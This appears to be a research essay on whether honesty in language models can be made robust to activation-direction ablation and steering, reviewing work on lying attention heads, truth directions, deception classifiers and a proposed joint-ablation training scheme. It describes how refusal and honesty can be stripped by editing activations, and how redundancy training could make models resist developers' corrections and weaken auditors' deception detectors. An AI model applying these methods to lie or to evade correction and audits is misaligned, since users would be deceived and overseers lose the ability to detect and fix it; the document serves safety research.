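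Experiments show that a classifier can sometimes read information that the model doesn't use, and that later layers can restore what an edit removed. Repeated removal still defeats refusal often enough to concern a defender. These results come from particular models and budgets and don't establish a rule for all readable behaviors.

An attacker with enough rounds may always be able to remove a linearly readable behavior while keeping damage to the model's other abilities acceptable, but this remains a conjecture. The opposite view, that training can move a behavior into nonlinear mechanisms that such attacks can't reach, has no better support. Coalson and Hong suspect that the last rounds of fail-closed training did this, but confirming it would require showing that refusal survives repeated searches for directions that control it, including searches that don't rely on averages.

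## Whether honesty could be distributed in this way

Almost all the research on redundancy concerns refusal. Losing honesty might be worse in one respect, because a fluent lie is harder to notice than a harmful answer the model should have refused to give. But it is unclear whether a model could store honesty redundantly, or whether deleting a direction would remove it.

### Knowing, deceiving and saying

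Three properties of a model are easy to confuse. A model represents what is true if its activations differ between true and false statements. It intends to deceive, in the limited sense that applies to models, if its processing selects a statement because it will mislead someone. It is disposed to say what it believes if its statements match its beliefs even when a false statement would serve its task better. A model's "belief" here is only the answer it gives consistently when nothing depends on the answer.

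A defender wants to protect the disposition. A model with mistaken beliefs can have it, and a very knowledgeable model can lack it.

Models seem to represent whether a statement is true separately from the answer they give. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label simple statements "True" or "False". Llama 3.1 8B labeled 97.1 percent correctly when the prompt demanded honesty and 10.3 percent when it demanded deception. A model can only invert its answers this reliably if it can distinguish true statements from false ones. Under either instruction, a linear classifier could also predict the model's answer from its middle layers. Long and colleagues infer that the model retains the fact and that later layers select the opposite word, though they acknowledge that classifiers can't prove this. Mistral 7B hardly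 obeyed the instruction to deceive and still labeled 92.2 percent of the statements correctly.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. One copy of GPT-2 learned to give correct answers normally and wrong ones when a trigger word appeared, while another learned only the wrong answers. The two gave the same false answers, but the activations of the copy that also knew the right ones were more spread out, with a 2.1 to 2.3 times higher share of their variation outside the eight main directions. But the trigger word also lengthens the prompt, and Nyoma notes that this measure can rise with length.

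### How honesty differs from refusal

A chat model usually settles on refusing by its first few words, but honesty applies to every statement in an answer, and a model can mislead in the fifth paragraph after four accurate ones. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a method for finding the sentence where a model commits to deception in its reasoning. In one example, the model goes back and forth between an investor's interests and the adviser's commission before choosing the product that pays the adviser more. A direction estimated at the end of the prompt could miss a decision made this late.

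How well a truth direction works depends on where the falsehood appears in a conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained linear classifiers on true and false statements in two 8-billion-parameter models. The classifiers worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood but poorly when small talk followed it. Ending each conversation with a request to check it for lies improved the results considerably, and even an unrelated request to count letters helped somewhat. An attacker who estimates a direction from the ends of conversations would face the same difficulty, as would a defender who trains against that direction.

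Honesty also depends on what the model believes. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a lie if the model believes it is false, and otherwise an honest mistake. By contrast, whether a request is harmful does not depend on the model, so refusal training can use the same labels for every model.

The same sentence is neither if a character says it in a story. An honest model must still be able to write fiction, play a role or argue a side it thinks is wrong, as long as the reader understands what it is doing. This makes much of the research on lying harder to interpret, because researchers usually get a lie from a model by asking for one, and a user who requests a false answer isn't deceived by it.

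### The attention heads behind requested lies

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce such lies. They used simple questions that the model nearly always answered correctly, and nearly always answered falsely when the prompt told it to lie. They then set the outputs of attention heads to zero, starting with the head whose removal reduced lying the most and adding one head at a time. With 12 of the 1,024 heads removed, the model gave false answers no more often than it made ordinary mistakes.

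Much of the processing took place at the few template tokens between the question and the answer. Around layers 10 to 12, these tokens collected information about the subject of the question and the instruction to lie, and the last token read the result around layer 13. Switching off the early and middle MLP layers at these tokens made the model tell the truth. This had little effect when the prompt asked for a true answer, so lying seems to need processing that truthful answers don't.

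Huan and colleagues also built a steering vector from 200 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asked for a truthful answer and the other for a lie. The vector was the main direction in the differences between the paired activations. They tested it on prompts that told the model to lie, which the model answered honestly 20 percent of the time without steering. Steering toward honesty in layers 10 to 15 raised this share to 60 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. Because these prompts asked for lies, the drop to zero doesn't show that steering can make a model lie to someone who asked for the truth.

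The steering that produced 60 percent honesty had small side effects, lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.3 to 59.7 percent. In a simulated sales conversation, steering toward honesty gave the agent a better tradeoff between honesty and sales than changing its prompt did.

The head experiment removed a model's ability to lie, whereas an attacker wants to remove its honesty. An attacker also can't tell from a difference-in-means direction alone whether ablating it would remove lying or honesty. Suppose the average projection on some direction is 0 when a model answers honestly and 3 when it lies. Ablation sets both to 0 and leaves the model honest, so an attacker would have to add 3 to make it lie. If honest answers had a projection of 3 and lies had 0, the same ablation would remove honesty. The difference-in-means direction is the same in both cases except for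 its sign.

The lying heads fit the first case better. If lies in general work like requested ones, direction ablation is the wrong attack on honesty and steering is the more serious threat. A backup would then have to keep the model honest while a lying signal is present, rather than replace a missing honesty signal.

### A direction that classifies but does not steer

Nyoma's work with ordinary chat models was less encouraging for anyone hoping to control deception. The experiment used three small models' honest and false answers about 24 facts. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations on 48 neutral prompts. A linear classifier trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.933, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer 93 percent of the time. The average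 was 0.821 when the method of eliciting the lies also changed. Some of this may reflect prompt length, because transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero after the honest prompts were padded to match the lies.

Nyoma then tried steering Qwen2.5 1.5B with the average difference between its activations on lies and on honest answers. Adding this vector did not produce a plausible false answer to any of eight questions, and subtracting it while the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. All eight answers had passed a looser test, which only checked whether the right word was missing, but they were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. At moderate strength, the vector made the model say it wasn't sure.

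This is compatible with the successful steering in Llama for several reasons. The AUC of 0.933 is for a classifier that uses similarity scores, while the steering used a different vector, computed from Qwen alone. *Rift* treats them as one deception direction, but the experiments don't establish that the vector that failed to steer would classify as well across models. Even a direction that classifies perfectly can carry information that the model doesn't use.

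The starting points also differed. Llama was prompted to lie, so the processing that invents false answers was already running, and steering only had to strengthen or weaken it. Nyoma added the vector to honest answers. A signal that marks an answer as a lie doesn't determine which false answer to give, and Qwen may have had nothing else to supply one.

That can't explain why subtracting the vector failed to restore the truth in Qwen but often restored it in Llama for Huan and colleagues. The remaining differences are that Llama is about five times larger, that Huan and colleagues steered six layers together, and that they computed their vector differently. Chance could also play a part, since eight failures in a row would happen about 17 percent of the time even if steering worked one time in five. In GPT-2 Small, a vector similar to Nyoma's did raise the average number of correct answers,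 from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

Most of the lies in *Rift* came from prompts that introduced a fiction game, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize fiction. Training a model to stay honest by resisting that direction could leave it unable to tell stories.

### Whether honest answers are more stable

Honesty might have some natural protection if models tend to return to it after being disturbed. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing some reasoning.

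Models that answered immediately favored honesty about 80 percent of the time. Reasoning made honest recommendations more common across the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. The arguments in the reasoning don't fully account for this. When a separate model read the reasoning without its conclusion, it identified about 97 percent of the cases that ended in honesty, but did no better than chance on those that ended in deception.

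Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of activation space. Rewording the dilemma, regenerating the answer and adding random noise to the activations all turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. Part of this asymmetry could arise because honesty is more common. A model that chose at random, with an 80 percent chance of honesty each time, would reverse 80 percent of its deceptive answers and 20 percent of its honest ones.

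A different test avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of answers that made the same choice and moved step by step from the activation behind one to the activation behind the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed the same along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Qwen3 4B, it stayed the same for every pair until the researchers added noise, and then honest and deceptive pairs differed only slightly.

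This modestly supports the idea that honesty is robust to accidents, but direction ablation is deliberate. An attacker picks the direction because removing it changes the behavior. The study also measured what models recommend to others, which may differ from what they say on their own behalf.

### What ablating a truth direction removes

A brief search found no experiment that ablates an honesty direction and then checks whether the model still says what it believes. The closest experiment tests judgments of truth. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) gave five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models short factual statements and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Ablating a single direction changed the answer to true statements from "Yes" to "No" in 98.6 to 100 percent of cases.

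They also applied the concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues had used for refusal. Ablating directions drawn from a five-dimensional cone still switched every answer in Qwen2.5 7B, but in Gemma 2 2B the share of switched answers fell to 27.1 percent. As with refusal, a large cone is not evidence of a backup.

The ablation may not have removed a judgment of truth. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues optimized the directions to produce "No" and tested ablation only on true statements, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored perfectly.

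The representation of truth does differ from refusal in its origin. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a chat assistant. They computed a truth direction and a refusal direction on each version and used both to intervene on the finished chat model:

| Direction computed on | Effect of adding or subtracting the truth direction | Harmful requests refused after ablating the refusal direction |
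|---|---|---|
| The chat model itself | 0.88 | 1% |
| The model before post-training | 0.90 | 95% |

The middle column shows, for statements about cities, what share of the largest possible change between "TRUE" and "FALSE" was achieved. Without any intervention, the chat model refused 98 percent of the harmful requests. The old truth direction therefore worked as well as the new one, but the old refusal direction was almost useless.

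So the model learns to represent the difference between true and false in pretraining, and post-training leaves that representation mostly intact. We can infer little from this about the disposition to be honest. Post-training may link honesty to the existing representation of truth, much as it seems to link refusal to an existing recognition of harm. If so, an attacker could break the link without removing the model's knowledge of what is true.

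### Pretraining against later training

If later training only attaches a behavior to existing representations, instilling honesty during pretraining might make it more durable. Some evidence suggests that dispositions from pretraining last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI systems gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model pretrained on ordinary data, after both received identical post-training. However, a model given extra text about badly behaved AI also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model, so exposure to more text about AI behavior, good or bad, may account for some of the benefit.

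*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, models from two pretraining curricula almost never produced misaligned text on their own, but still differed when given prompts designed to draw it out. Ordinary testing would miss this difference. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviors learned in fine-tuning, while behaviors learned in pretraining were far more robust.

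None of these results involves ablation. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested ablation, but on refusal. The study used versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose developers had built safety into the pretraining data in stages. They removed unsafe text, rewrote some of it as cautionary or educational material, tagged harmful content, and added examples of refusals. The version with all of these measures kept most of its refusals after ablation. The version with only the filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other version before ablation, but lost many of its refusals afterward.

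The test used only 50 harmful prompts, and the attack may have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each class's average from its activations and then took the direction of greatest variation. This removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that a difference-in-means attack relies on. The attack still reduced refusals in GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 but had no effect on Qwen3.

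Agnihotri and colleagues also compared pretraining recipes with one another. To find out whether pretraining itself helps, someone would have to instill the same disposition in one model during pretraining and in a matching model after pretraining, then ablate it in both. No such comparison has turned up for honesty or refusal.

### A proposal for training redundant honesty

The following is a proposal, not an experimental result. It adapts the joint ablation that Coalson and Hong used for refusal. Each round of joint ablation finds a new direction, removes it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to behave as before.

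The prompts should rest on facts the model is known to have. The simplest way to ensure this is to put the fact in the prompt, which might include a shop's notes listing a used laptop's battery life as one hour. For general knowledge, researchers would ask the model each question several times without any pressure and keep the questions it answers consistently.

Each fact would then appear in two settings. In the pressure setting, the model earns a commission on a laptop and a customer asks about the battery. In the fiction setting, a user asks for a scene in which a dishonest shop assistant sells the same laptop. The false sentence about the battery could be identical in both, so the model would have to learn to tell whether anyone is being misled. Some of the pressure prompts should call for long answers that reach the fact late. Others should include the start of the model's answer with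 a lie already in it, since fail-closed training left Llama 3 8B vulnerable to prefilled answers.

The target answers would come from the original model's replies to the plain question. If the model believes something false, the target should state that belief, with whatever doubt the model expresses, because correcting it would train knowledge instead of honesty. Targets should also include important facts when a customer asks whether anything is wrong with the laptop. Huan and colleagues could steer lies of omission and outright false statements separately, so training only against false statements might not protect against lies of omission.

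In each round, the researchers would search for a direction whose removal makes the current model lie under pressure. They would need to reject directions whose removal only erases the model's knowledge of the fact in question. They could check for this with a quiz in which the right answer wins a prize. A model that has become willing to lie for gain should still answer correctly, but one that no longer knows the fact will fail.

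If lying is an active signal, removing directions may never make the model lie. The edit could then replace each projection with its average during lies:

h' = h − QQᵀh + QQᵀm

Q holds the directions found so far, as in joint ablation, and m is the model's average activation when it lies. When m has no projection on these directions, this is ordinary joint ablation.

The training loss would be

L = L_honest + λ₁L_fiction + λ₂L_keep

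L_honest = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t, edit)

L_fiction = Σ_t KL(P₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, y_<t, edit))

L_honest makes the honest answer y to a pressure prompt x likely while the edit is active. L_fiction keeps the edited model's stories and role-play close to those of the original model, P₀. L_keep keeps the model close to P₀ on fiction and ordinary tasks when the edit is not active. Coalson and Hong protected harmless behavior only in the unedited model. Protecting fiction only there could teach the model to stop writing it whenever a direction is missing.

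### The lying rate as directions disappear

The test would plot the lying rate against k, the number of directions an attacker has removed. The attacker estimates each direction on the finished model, with all earlier removals in place. *Caught in the Act* (2025) and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) already apply iterative nullspace projection, which finds directions by training classifiers, to deception. A classifier may find a direction that the model doesn't use, so the attacker should also try differences in means and optimized directions, and the plot should show the most successful attack at each k.

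The lying rate should cover only facts that the model still knows. Suppose the model faces 200 pressure prompts after several removals, still answers correctly on 160 of the facts when quizzed, and makes false statements about 40 of those 160 under pressure. The lying rate is 40/160, or 25 percent. False statements about the 40 facts it got wrong in the quiz would count as ignorance.

Different outcomes would suggest different mechanisms:

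| Lying rate as k grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Jumps at k = 1 | One mechanism, or copies that a single combined direction removes |
| Climbs steadily | Several directions share the load |
| Stays low, then jumps | Separate copies, until the last one is gone |
| Stays low throughout | A mechanism that linear removal doesn't reach, or a weak attack |

Comparison models should include the original, one trained on the same honest answers without any edits, and one trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. Removing k random directions would show how much lying comes from general damage. The same plot should include curves for general knowledge and the quality of permitted fiction, because a model that can only recite facts would also have a low lying rate.

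### The cost to correction and auditing

A model that keeps its honesty through an attacker's edits may also resist its developers' edits. No experiment seems to have measured this drawback, so claims about it rest mostly on argument.

Developers may need to correct a flawed version of honesty. Training might teach a model to reveal a customer's private details because withholding them looks like deception, or to add corrections to a novelist's dialogue. The backups that hinder an attacker would also hinder a developer who tried to switch off such behavior by steering. Fine-tuning would probably still work, as it did against INSEP. But INSEP doesn't build redundancy, so a redundant model might take more training to change.

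The harm to audits could be larger. Auditors can use linear classifiers to look for deception that a model's output doesn't reveal, and these classifiers have little accuracy to lose. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports one with an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8 percent of cases when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold was set for 1 percent.

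Joint ablation could weaken the signals auditors use to detect deception. In the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, the last five refusal directions hardly activated on any kind of prompt. If honesty training weakened signals of deception in the same way, the model might lie less often, but auditors would miss a larger share of its lies. Auditors may also steer a model into lying on purpose to check that their detectors work, and they would lose these test cases if the model resisted steering.

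One argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an attacker could use a model stripped of its honesty to sell, advise and persuade while it looked like an ordinary assistant, with no refusals or broken text to warn its users. The developer can still keep a copy from before the joint ablation training for steering experiments or as a starting point for corrections. Audits that rely on asking the model questions would also be more trustworthy if its honesty were harder to disturb.

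Auditing a copy from before the training doesn't settle how the released model behaves, because the copy is a different model. The protection may also be of little use. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model, and ordinary models already lie when a prompt tells them to, as Llama 3.1 8B did in about nine cases out of ten. The training might also generalize too far. A model trained to stay honest when its activations are edited might learn to preserve its behavior under edits in general, including behavior its developers haven't discovered yet.

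The case against distributing honesty in this way seems stronger for a model that stays on a company's servers, because customers can't edit its activations, while the company's auditors regularly need to. The arguments are more evenly balanced for open-weight models. A developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so it loses less by making the model resist correction.

Researchers could measure both drawbacks. They could train a deliberately flawed honesty rule into two versions of a model, one with joint ablation and one without, then count how many fine-tuning examples each version needs before it drops the rule. They could also compare how many lies a classifier catches in each version at the same false-alarm rate.
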